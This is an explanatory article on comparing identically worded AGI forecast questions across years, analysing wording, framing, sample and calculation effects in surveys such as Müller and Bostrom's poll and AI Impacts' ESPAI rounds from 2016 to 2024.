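# Comparing identically worded AGI forecast questions across years

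## What a like-for-like comparison is and why wording matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly means AI that can do the range of work people do, but the term has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses it mainly for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other researchers require AI to be able to do every task, every occupation, or every task that needs only thinking. According to the RAND review, expert forecasts of AGI have moved over the past five years from around the middle of the century toward the near term. It is harder to tell how far they have really moved, because forecasts from different years often answer different questions. A like-for-like comparison avoids this problem by using only questions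 whose wording did not change.

The usual summary of a forecast is its 50% year, the year by which a person or group thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. Some of these forecasts come from surveys, in which researchers question a chosen group. Others come from forecasting platforms, websites that let people enter and revise forecasts and combine them into a running estimate. Users of the platform Metaculus, for example, forecast when machines will do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their running estimate has stood at 11 April 2028. A platform question normally has resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine when and how it is settled.

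Researchers who repeat a survey can put the same question to a fresh sample each time, which makes it a repeated cross-section. One example is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts first ran in 2016 among authors at leading AI venues and has repeated since, including in 2022 and 2023. The General Social Survey of the American public is an older example. Smith's *Repeated cross-sectional research* presents it as part of a programme for monitoring change and stability in attitudes. In a panel, researchers instead return to the same people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the institute's monthly survey of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters.

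Smith and Stephenson, in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, give two purposes for asking one person the same question twice: to calculate measurement error and to measure true change. A single changed answer could reflect either. Still, surveying the same panel each time rules out the possibility, always present with cross-sections, that only the group's membership changed and not its opinions.

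There are also two common ways to record the answer. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents are given 10%, 50% and 90% and name the number of years for each. In the fixed-years framing, they are given numbers of years, such as 10, 25 and 50, and name a probability for each. The choice of framing affects the answers, even though both framings sample the same curve of rising probability and logically should agree. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a report on the 2016 ESPAI, found this effect in every question of this kind that it tried.

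### The arithmetic of a false shift

Suppose researchers ask about AGI in one year, ask again some years later in different words, and have the same respondents both times. The difference between the two published 50% years then splits into two parts:

*apparent change = change under the old wording + wording gap at the later date*

The wording gap is the difference between the answers that similar people give at the same time to two differently worded questions. When forecasts from different years answer differently worded questions, this gap makes up part of the difference between them, and only the rest is a change of mind.

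Comparing answers to differently worded questions can give the wrong direction of change, as an invented example shows. In 2015, a group answers question A with the year 2050. By 2025, the group is more optimistic about progress and would answer question A with 2045, but it is asked only question B, which describes a harder achievement, and answers 2060. The published forecasts appear to move ten years later because the harder wording adds fifteen years, while the group's own views moved five years earlier (−5 + 15 = +10).

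The formula holds by definition, whatever the numbers. The practical trouble is that the 2045 in this story is an answer to a question nobody put. A reader who has only 2050 and 2060 cannot tell a gap of fifteen years from no gap at all. The only way to fill the hole is to ask both wordings in the same year, ideally of randomly chosen halves of one sample. (Asking both in the earlier year would serve as well. The apparent change also equals the change under the new wording plus the gap at the earlier date.)

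The opposite error occurs when the later question describes an easier achievement. A group that has not changed its mind will then seem to expect AGI sooner, and a group that has moved its forecast earlier will seem to have moved it further than it did. Since AGI forecasts have been moving earlier, this is the error to look for in recent comparisons.

Differently worded questions can produce large gaps even within a small and like-minded group. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a poll of 21 participants at a 2009 AGI conference. The 50% year was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing a Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human's) and 2045 for Nobel-level research. A question writer could defend any of the three as a sign of human-level AI, and that choice alone moves the answer by up to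 15 years. The gap was far larger in the 2016 ESPAI, where the forecast was 45 years for machines that outdo humans at every task and 122 years for a logically similar question about every occupation.

### The rule against changing the measure

Survey researchers faced this problem long before anyone polled experts on AGI, and their rule is to keep the measure the same when measuring change. In 1968, the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan argued that repeated surveys can detect any social change large enough to be interesting, provided that researchers rigorously standardize their concepts, scales and survey techniques.

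The evidence behind the rule comes largely from split-ballot experiments, in which researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups and give each a different version of a question. Schuman and Scott (1989), in *Response Effects Over Time*, analysed two such experiments that the General Social Survey ran in 1974 and repeated in 1982. One compared questions with and without a "don't know" option, and the other compared an agree-or-disagree statement with a forced choice between alternatives. In both experiments, the form of the question affected the answers in 1974, and the effects were generally the same in 1982. However, the two forms led to similar conclusions about how opinion had changed between those years.

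The wording gap was about the same in 1974 and 1982, so it cancelled out in comparisons that used the same form in both years. The result is encouraging for the study of AGI forecasts, where every available question is flawed, because researchers can still use a flawed question to measure change if they keep the flaw constant. Comparing one form in 1974 with the other in 1982 would have included the whole gap in the apparent trend.

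The result carries over only to a limited extent, because Schuman and Scott studied attitudes and a 50% year is a different kind of quantity. If a group comes to expect everything sooner, the number of years between an easier and a harder milestone will probably shrink too. Something like this happened in the ESPAI between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Sarma and colleagues note that the estimate for every task came forward by 13 years and the estimate for every occupation by 48. Both figures are like-for-like, but the second is almost four times the first. An analyst therefore can't measure a wording gap once and subtract it from comparisons in later years, because the gap may have changed by then.

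Answers to probability questions about remote events can be even more sensitive to wording. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), recounts a survey, published in 2023, on the chance of human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in percent gave a median of 5%. With a "1 in X" form that also listed the odds of some other events for comparison, the estimate was 750,000 times lower, or about one in 15 million. Because the second form changed the unit and added reference points, the experiment does not separate their effects. A 50% year sits in the middle of the probability scale and should be less exposed to this effect, but the survey shows that answers can change enormously when the substance of a question barely changes.

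### What else can differ

A like-for-like comparison requires identical wording, but that alone is not enough. Three other things can change the published 50% year even if no respondent's opinion changes.

Answers to an identically worded question can change between surveys because different people respond. In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia predicted that machines would outdo humans at every task in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America predicted 74 years. A later sample with more people who studied in Asia would tend to give an earlier date.

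Besides the two framings, surveys differ in the answers they offer, and some sets of answers are too coarse to yield a 50% year. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. He offered four answers: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", which could mean 2042 or 2500.

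The last is the calculation researchers use to turn hundreds of individual answers into one number. Different methods give different results. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* lists four choices that an analyst makes. It rates the impact of combining respondents with the median instead of the mean as high, and the impact of fitting more flexible curves to their answers as minimal.

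### A worked example: HLMI from 2012 to 2017

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom, both then at Oxford University, sent a questionnaire to about 550 people and received 170 replies. They wanted to avoid terms associated with a particular school of thought, such as "artificial general intelligence", so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that can perform "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents were told to assume that scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI existing, choosing between 2012 and 5000 or ticking "never". The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 across all respondents, and between 2040 and 2050 in each of the four groups surveyed.

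Grace and colleagues reused the term HLMI in the first ESPAI in 2016, with a stricter definition based on Müller and Bostrom's. Under the new definition, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 352 researchers who responded had all published at one of two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Their aggregate forecast, a single probability curve computed from all their answers, gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, by 2061.

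These two surveys use the same label, HLMI, and their forecasts are 21 years apart, but the figures do not show that experts pushed HLMI back by that much in three or four years. Such a delay would also be odd, since deep learning was producing one success after another at the time.

The definitions differ at almost every point. "Most human professions" became "every task", "at least as well" became "better", and the newer definition added a condition on cost. Grace and colleagues say in their supplement that their version is more demanding, and that earlier surveys with less demanding notions should, other things being equal, predict earlier dates. The older definition is arguably stricter on one point, because it describes one intelligence that can do most professions, whereas a crowd of specialised machines would satisfy the newer one. Overall, the newer wording very likely produces later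 dates, and the 21-year difference is the sum of that wording effect and any change in forecasts under the old wording. A wording effect of 21 years would mean that forecasts had not changed, while one of 30 years would mean that they had moved nine years earlier. We can't tell which happened, because nobody put the 2012 wording to the 2016 sample.

The respondents differed as well. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, whose organisers describe participants as committed to bringing the field back to general intelligence. The 50% year was 2040 for this group and 2050 for the 29 people who replied from among the 100 most cited authors in AI. If the most cited authors are the fairer match for the ESPAI sample, the shift is 11 years rather than 21, before accounting for any difference in wording.

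The two teams also calculated their results differently. Müller and Bostrom reported the median of individual 50% years and left out the 4% of respondents who ticked "never" at that level. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. They also used both answer framings, while Müller and Bostrom used only fixed probabilities. Such choices can change the comparison considerably. The *mean* of the 50% years in the 2012/13 data was 2081, pulled upward by a few very late answers. Comparing that mean with Grace and colleagues' 2061 would suggest that experts' forecasts had moved 20 years earlier.

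One other survey nearly supplies the missing number. In January and February 2017, Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, used Müller and Bostrom's definition with new respondents: 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts, and 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2061 among the conference authors, 2065 among the robotics experts, and 2039 among the readers.

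| Survey | What HLMI must do | Who answered | Answer format | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012/13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 170 people in four groups, 72 of them from AGI conferences | Any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never" | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 352 machine learning authors | Both framings, averaged | 2061 |
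| Walsh, early 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 200 AI conference authors | Six dates from 2025 to 2100, "after 2100" or "never" | 2061 |
| Walsh, early 2017 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 548 readers of a news site | As above | 2039 |

The third row complicates the simplest explanation. If the AI conference authors are a fair substitute for the ESPAI sample, the easier and harder definitions both produced 2061, and the stricter wording explains none of the 21 years. That is possible, since respondents may react to the general idea of human-level AI and overlook the details of the definition. But the substitution is rough. Walsh's respondents first had to judge whether machines were likely to take over each of 70 occupations, which might well have made them think harder about the remaining jobs. They also could not choose a date between 2050 and 2075,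 and both expert medians were interpolated within that interval.

Walsh suspected that the difference came from who was surveyed, and had conjectured in advance that experts outside the AGI community would be more cautious. The last row fits this. Under the same definition, the newspaper readers' forecast is one year earlier than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, the AI authors' is 21 years later and the roboticists' is 25 years later. Because the surveys polled different groups, these comparisons are not like-for-like, even with the same definition, and they do not show that any group of experts changed its opinion between 2012 and 2017.

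Even careful researchers lose track of the definitions. In the body of their paper, Grace and colleagues call Walsh's question "almost identical to ours" and take the agreement between the two results as a sign that their conclusions are robust. Yet their supplement describes the definition Walsh used as less demanding. For this comparison they also give their own result as 2057, although 45 years from 2016 is 2061. They say they are comparing medians, so they may have summarised the same answers in a second way.

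Müller and Bostrom put their questionnaire online and suggested that a later study repeat it exactly. Repeating it with the same four groups in 2016 would have supplied the number that the comparison lacks. They also wrote that, in hindsight, they might have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people do, but an exact repeat would have had to keep that ambiguity.

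### One label, several descriptions

The abbreviation HLMI has continued to acquire new meanings. *Forecasting AI Progress* surveyed 296 people who had presented at the two conferences that the first ESPAI drew on, and asked when machines would collectively be able to perform almost all economically relevant tasks. The paper calls this "human-level machine intelligence" and compares its results with those of 2016. It uses HLMI for both notions, but spells out the first word where the difference matters.

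Definitions also change when other people restate them. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts and gives the ESPAI definition as doing every task "better or more cheaply than humans", but the questionnaire uses "and". The "or" version is much easier to meet, because it would count a machine that did a job worse than a person but at a lower cost.

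A recent survey shows how easily this could produce a false shift. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest and researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, launched a yearly survey in which people predict AI progress over the next year. The first round ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Two organisations involved in the analysis have since described its one longer-term question differently. Epoch AI, a research group, wrote that HLMI here meant unaided machines that accomplish "every task" better and more cheaply than human workers, "seemingly including robotics". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says it meant AIs that are better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Both report a median 50% year of 2030.

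*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) prints the question as respondents saw it. The question concerns machines that can accomplish "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers", so it excludes robotics. Epoch AI's description, which appeared in a post the group wrote with the survey's makers, matches the ESPAI's definition nearly word for word and presumably came from it. The AI Futures Project kept "cognitive" but dropped the condition on cost.

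Someone who relied on the first description could reasonably compare the 2030 forecast with the ESPAI's 2047, from its 2023 round, and report that the expected date of the same event had moved 17 years earlier in little more than a year. Part of that difference comes from the wording, since a machine that doesn't have to lay bricks or nurse patients should arrive sooner. Another part, perhaps the larger, comes from who was surveyed. AI Digest recruited mostly through its posts on X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior, with short timelines and a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe. About a quarter of them reported no professional or academic experience in AI.

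OpenAI announced its o3 model while that round was open, and the survey's makers updated some of the background figures shown to respondents. The best score on one test of programming skill rose from 55% to about 72%. Binksmith and colleagues found that benchmark forecasts made after the announcement were generally more bullish. So even within one round, two people could answer an identically worded question a few weeks apart with different information in front of them.

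The survey's second round, for 2026, closed on 25 January and included questions on benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion. As of December 2026, no new answer to the HLMI question appears to be public, so the survey has only one data point and cannot yet show a trend. If another figure is published, the first thing to check is whether the question still includes the word "cognitive".

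## The researcher survey question on machines outdoing humans at every task, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in four rounds of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The year by which the aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 13-year shift between the last two of these forecasts may reflect a change in researchers' views, but it could also come from changes in the question or in who answered it.

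### The question and its condition

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the question in full. Respondents first read the definition, which is unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then read instructions to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as being accepted onto a jury, to "think feasibility, not adoption", and finally to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

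Some of these clauses make the answer later, and others make it earlier. Because machines must manage *every* task, the answer depends on the hardest one. A researcher who expects machines to win at almost everything by 2035, but at plumbing only in 2070, should answer 2070. A surgical robot that outperforms surgeons but costs ten times as much doesn't count. But respondents can disregard laws, habits and slow purchasing, since the machines only have to be feasible. And without the exception for juries, a literal-minded researcher might answer "never", because no machine can be a human juror.

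Because the forecast is conditional on scientific activity continuing, respondents should leave out the possibility of a war or an economic collapse that stops research. The published 50% years are therefore probably earlier than the same researchers' unconditional forecasts would be. The condition helps comparison between years, because greater worry about war since the last round should not lead respondents to give later dates.

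Half of the respondents to the HLMI question answer in the fixed-probabilities framing and half in the fixed-years framing.

### Changes to the questionnaire between rounds

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the questions as "almost entirely identical" every year, which leaves room for some changes. The exceptions it gives are minor edits to the descriptions of specific tasks, to keep them accurate, and the addition of new questions. The organisation's page on the 2023 round has its own list of notable differences from 2022, and the 2025 journal paper on the two rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, adds one more. Together they come to this:

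| Change | Where it occurred | Bearing on the HLMI question |
|---|---|---|
| Minor edits to task descriptions | Between rounds | None |
| New questions | 2023 and other rounds | Text unchanged, surroundings possibly different |
| New order and flow of questions | 2023 | Text unchanged, surroundings possibly different |
| A time limit in one version of the extinction question | 2023, some respondents | None |
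| An extra example in a question about safety research | 2023, half of those asked | None |
| Six publication venues instead of two | 2023 | Different people answer |

The HLMI definition does not appear among the changes. The best evidence that AI Impacts left it alone is that it kept a known error in the question's answer options. Most questions in the fixed-years framing offered 10, 20 and 50 years, but the HLMI question offered 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote that the discrepancy entered an earlier survey by accident and that they kept it for consistency. Having done that, they are unlikely to have reworded the definition without saying so.

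AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the 2022 survey as a rerun of the 2016 one, with almost all questions identical. It notes that the 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* used many reworded questions and a different definition of HLMI. The 2019 survey therefore can't fill the gap in the series, and nobody knows whether forecasts under the original wording stayed flat between 2016 and 2022 or changed and then returned.

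The definition appears in print in two versions that differ slightly in wording but not in meaning. In the journal paper, it opens with "is achieved when", while on AI Impacts' page respondents are asked to "say we have" HLMI when the condition is met. Respondents probably saw the second version, since the survey's question on occupations opens in the same way.

So the HLMI question was very probably not among those that changed from 2016 to 2023. However, AI Impacts introduces the exceptions in its FAQ with "e.g.", so the list may be incomplete. The new order of questions in 2023 matters more, because earlier questions affect how people answer later ones. Grace and colleagues mention preceding questions as one possible reason why forecasts for every occupation run some 70 years later than forecasts for every task. If earlier questions can shift forecasts by even a fraction of that gap, the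 reordering could have moved the HLMI date noticeably, and we can't tell from the published results how much or in which direction.

The evidence for 2024 is weaker. It consists of AI Impacts' general assurance about "every year", which it gave after that round took place but before it published the results.

### Who received the survey and who answered

According to the paper on the 2016 round, the survey team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 21% responded.

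The 2022 round drew on the same two conferences. AI Impacts approached only a random half of the authors, because it was sharing the email addresses with another survey. In 2023 it added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to every author whose address it could find. It found addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 names, and emails to 1,607 of those addresses bounced or failed.

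| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey open | 2016 | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Authors of papers from | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Authors contacted | 1,634 | roughly 4,300 | 18,459 at working addresses |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Respondents in all | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Respondents to the HLMI question | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |

The number of authors contacted in 2022 is calculated from the response rate and the number of respondents. The 2016 count of 259 answers was taken before data cleaning, while the later counts include only valid answers.

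Far fewer people answered the HLMI question than took the survey because AI Impacts assigned questions at random to keep the questionnaire short. Random assignment made the sample smaller but did not bias it. Most respondents received the HLMI question, and the rest received its counterpart on occupations.

Some details of the fieldwork also changed. In 2023 AI Impacts ran a pilot in which it offered $50 to one group of about 1,000 authors and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the reward to everyone. The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. However, the share with a valid HLMI answer was 62% in both rounds, which makes it less likely that the comparison was skewed by a particular kind of researcher quitting before that question.

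The share of unusable answers rose, however. Across all the questions about dates, the exclusions that Grace and colleagues list come to about 4% of answers in 2022 and nearly 8% in 2023. Most of the excluded answers were incomplete or gave an event a lower probability of having happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The larger sample may have included more people who rushed through the survey for the payment. Still, over 90% of answers were kept in both rounds, and the extra exclusions seem unlikely to explain much of a 13-year shift.

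### Thirteen years in fourteen months

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years between the two | 36 | 31 | 20 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the year by which researchers' aggregate forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing humans at every task moved 14 years earlier. Thirteen years of that shift occurred in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The forecast had moved by only one year in the previous six years, a period in which machines beat the best human Go players and learned to write passable prose.

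The 2016 and 2022 surveys gave nearly the same 50% year with different respondents, and the 2023 result is far from both. This also makes it less likely that the 2022 sample was unusually cautious by chance and the drop in 2023 was only a return to normal.

The 10% year changed less. Researchers taken together gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in 2022 and by 2027 in 2023, so the 2023 date was still two years later than the 2016 one. The curve became steeper over those seven years, with the gap between the 10% and 50% years shrinking from 36 years to 20. The statement that researchers moved their forecasts 14 years earlier is therefore true only of the 50% year.

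The 2023 shift to 2047 is 12 or 13 years, depending on which publication is used for the 2022 forecast. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early summary of the 2022 round, gives the 50% year as 2059, or 37 years away. The journal paper gives 2060 but also describes the 2022 forecast as 37 years. Rounding would explain this, since 37 years and some months from the summer of 2022 falls close to the start of 2060.

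A related choice, whether to report the forecast as a date or as the time remaining, makes a bigger difference. Dates are the better measure of a change in opinion, because the time remaining shrinks each year even if nobody changes their mind. A group that firmly expects HLMI in 2061 will say 45 years in 2016 and 39 in 2022. The early summary gives both the date and the wait, which had shortened by about eight years since 2016, from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years were the time between the surveys. From 2016 to 2023 the wait fell by 21 years, from 45 to 24, and the passage of time accounts for seven of them.

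Grace and colleagues describe the period before the 2023 round as eventful. It included the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety, and the first moves by several governments toward regulating AI. Researchers may have changed their forecasts because of what language models could suddenly do or because of the publicity. The timing fits both explanations equally well, and the survey can't separate them because it had no round between August 2022 and October 2023.

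### Testing the difference with Yuen's test

Grace and colleagues checked whether the gap between the 2022 and 2023 answers was larger than chance would produce, since any two samples of researchers will differ somewhat. A t-test, the usual tool for comparing two groups, compares their averages, which make little sense here because some respondents answered "never" or "infinity". The team recorded such answers as 100 million years in the 2023 data. If five respondents answered 5, 10, 20 and 40 years and "never", their average would be about 20 million years.

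Yuen's test gets round this with trimmed means. The analyst cuts a fixed share of the lowest and highest answers from each group and averages what is left. In the invented example, cutting one answer at each end leaves 10, 20 and 40, with a mean of about 23 years. The test statistic is the difference between the two trimmed means divided by an estimate of its uncertainty:

*T = (M₂₀₂₂ − M₂₀₂₃) / √(d₂₀₂₂ + d₂₀₂₃)*

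Here *M* is a group's trimmed mean, and *d* is the uncertainty of that mean, calculated for each group as

*d = (n − 1)s² / (h(h − 1))*

where *n* is the number of answers, *h* is the number left after trimming, and *s²* is the variance once the analyst has replaced each trimmed answer with the nearest one that remained. The version that Grace and colleagues used finds the significance level by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of new samples from the data and counting how often chance alone produces a *T* as large as the real one.

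For HLMI, the trimmed means differed by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4, *T* = 4.96). If the two populations of researchers had the same trimmed mean, a difference this large would turn up about once in 10,000 tries (*p* = .0001).

The test covers only respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, about half of those who answered the question in 2023. These respondents state their 50% year directly. The team presumably left out the others because an analyst has to infer their 50% year from a fitted curve.

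The interval applies to the trimmed mean of one half of the sample, whereas the headline 13 years comes from the aggregate forecast of the full sample, so the interval is not a margin of error for that figure. Grace and colleagues say they compared the predicted *time until* a 50% chance, and the rounds were fourteen months apart. If the test used the raw number of years, a little over one of the 12.5 years reflects the passage of time, and the predicted dates moved by about 11 years. The interval would still be far from zero.

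A significance test only assesses whether chance could explain a difference between surveys. If the 2023 survey reached a different kind of researcher, that would also produce a small *p*-value, and a larger sample would make it even smaller.

### Whether different respondents explain the shift

The most obvious possible cause of the earlier forecast is the expansion from two venues to six. The first two rounds drew on the same two conferences and gave almost the same 50% year, and the forecast moved earlier in the round that added new venues. ICLR is close in subject to the original pair, but AAAI and IJCAI cover a wider range of AI research, and their authors may have had different expectations all along.

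Because the 2023 survey still included the original conferences, Grace and colleagues could check directly whether adding four venues had changed the forecast. They compared respondents who had published in NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, with those who had published only in the added venues. The two groups' 50% years for HLMI differed by 0.25 years. The second group made up 42% of the sample, so including it would have moved the overall result of 2047 by about a tenth of a year, earlier or later.

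This rules out the change in venues as an explanation, but the researchers publishing at NeurIPS and ICML may still have differed between rounds, since the conferences' authors change from year to year. A wave of newcomers to the field would have altered the sample even with the venues fixed. In the 2023 responses, neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on the HLMI forecast, which offers some reassurance that such a change would not have mattered much. But those comparisons used groups of only 36 to 65 people each, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

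In all three rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2023 the Asia-educated group's forecast was 11 years earlier than that of everyone else combined.

Only an extreme change in the share of such respondents could produce the observed shift. About 39% of the 2023 respondents to the HLMI question who gave a region had taken their first degree in Asia. If the gap between the groups is 11 years, then raising the Asia-educated share by ten percentage points brings the overall forecast forward by roughly one year. Going all the way from a sample with nobody from Asia to one with nobody from anywhere else would yield about 11 years, still short of 13. (The aggregate is an average of curves and not of dates, so this arithmetic is approximate.)

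The gap may have been wider in earlier rounds. In 2016 the forecasts of the Asia-educated and North American groups were 44 years apart. If the gap was still that wide in 2022, the share of respondents educated in Asia would have had to rise by about 30 percentage points in fourteen months, from under a tenth to 39%, to explain the 13-year shift. Nothing about the two conferences suggests so large a change. A smaller rise is quite possible and may have contributed a year or two.

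### Non-response and the change between rounds

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, a point critics have emphasized. Commenting on a forum post of the results (Grace 2024, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*), one reader doubted the value of surveys with such low response rates. The reader suspected that researchers who worry little about AI had not opened the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also raised the possibility of a bias toward alarm. Both criticisms concern the survey's questions about catastrophe, but the forecast dates could also be biased if people who expect HLMI soon are more eager to respond.

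A constant bias of this kind would distort every 50% year in the series but largely cancel out in the differences between them. To create the shift from 2060 to 2047, the pattern of non-response would have had to change between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The response rate fell only from 17% to 15%, but the mix of respondents could have changed more. After ChatGPT's release, a message about the future of AI may have attracted people who would have deleted it a year earlier. AI Impacts also notes that its past surveys had received a lot of public attention, so more recipients may have recognised the 2023 invitation.

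AI Impacts replies to the general charge that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that respondents answered on average 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. It also reports that only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought beforehand to when HLMI would arrive.

That last figure puts a rough limit on how much an influx of enthusiasts could have moved the result. In 2023 the average of the individual curves reached 50% in 2047. If all of the 7.6% were certain that HLMI would arrive by then, and none of them would have answered in 2022, the average without them would be about 46%. The 2023 curve rises by 40 percentage points between 2027 and 2047, so four points correspond to perhaps two or three years. Such an influx could explain part of the shift, but far from all of it.

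The calculation does not cover sceptics who stayed away, and they are harder to account for. AI Impacts looked up public information on 589 non-respondents in 2023 and compared them with 369 respondents. People in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. Researchers educated in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, which by itself would make the published date slightly too late. Most of the characteristics showed no significant link with HLMI forecasts.

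This check is of limited use for comparing rounds because it was done only for 2023. It shows that the 2023 sample was fairly representative on the traits one can look up, but not that the 2022 sample was equally representative. A similar check of the 2022 non-respondents would be more informative than any further analysis of the 2023 ones. For non-response alone to explain a drop of 13 years, there would have to have been a large and sudden change in who was willing to answer, with nearly the same response rate and no sign of the change in the traits that AI Impacts measured. A change of opinion is a much simpler explanation for most of the drop.

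### The 2024 round

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It again surveyed researchers who had published at top AI venues. This round had 43% fewer respondents than the 2,778 in 2023, but the announcement calls it the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time. That description fits the 2023 round and was perhaps copied from it.

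The announcement gives no 50% year for HLMI, so the last figure in this comparison is 2047. The phrase "sooner than we thought" suggests that forecasts moved earlier again, but it doesn't show by how much or whether the HLMI forecast was one of them. A figure from this round belongs in the series only if it comes from the aggregate forecast for machines outdoing humans at every task, calculated as before.

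The report came out in 2026, but its respondents answered in 2024, without knowing about the AI systems released in between, so their forecast does not represent 2026 opinion. The delay matters more than usual in this series because the forecast once shifted by 13 years in fourteen months.

AI Impacts lists no survey round after 2024. The 2023 result is still the standard figure. Sarma and colleagues cited its 2047 forecast in April 2026, two and a half years after researchers answered the survey.

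## Keeping the answer format and the calculation constant

The 2023 forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) combines answers to two framings of the question. Grace and colleagues report that respondents given the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those given the fixed-years framing put it 34 years away, though both groups read the same definition. The published combined figure was 24 years.

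If AI Impacts had repeated the survey a week later with the same researchers, and none of them had changed their minds, dropping the fixed-years framing would have changed the result from 24 years to 17. HLMI would have seemed seven years closer. Dropping the fixed-probabilities framing instead would have made HLMI seem ten years further away. Each of these false shifts is more than half the size of the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

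### The framing effect in the raw answers

The gap between the framings is already there before any calculation. The median answers to the 2023 HLMI question, from AI Impacts' reanalysis of that round, were as follows:

| Fixed probabilities: years until HLMI has this chance | Median answer | Fixed years: chance of HLMI within this time | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
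| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The typical respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance within 20 years in one framing and a 30% chance in the other. The framing also affected forecasts for the automation of retail sales work. About 85% of the fixed-probabilities group expected a 50% chance by 2043 or sooner, but the fixed-years group's median probability for 2043 was only 50%.

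Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years framing produced later forecasts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Because the effect persists, AI Impacts has to keep the mix of framings constant as well as the wording. Each respondent gets one framing throughout the survey, and AI Impacts says later surveys have kept every framing that showed an effect in earlier rounds.

Data cleaning could still change the balance between the framings, because some errors, such as giving probabilities that add up to 100% across the three dates, are typical of the fixed-years framing. The team discarded about 2% of all date answers in 2022 and about 4% in 2023, either for this error or for probabilities that fell over time. Even if every discarded answer had come from the fixed-years half, that half's share of the sample would have dropped by less than one percentage point between the rounds. Because the framings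 give dates 17 years apart, this would have moved the combined date by a month or two.

Müller and Bostrom used only the framing that gives earlier dates, so part of the 21-year difference between their poll and the first ESPAI probably comes from the answer format.

### Comparing each framing with itself

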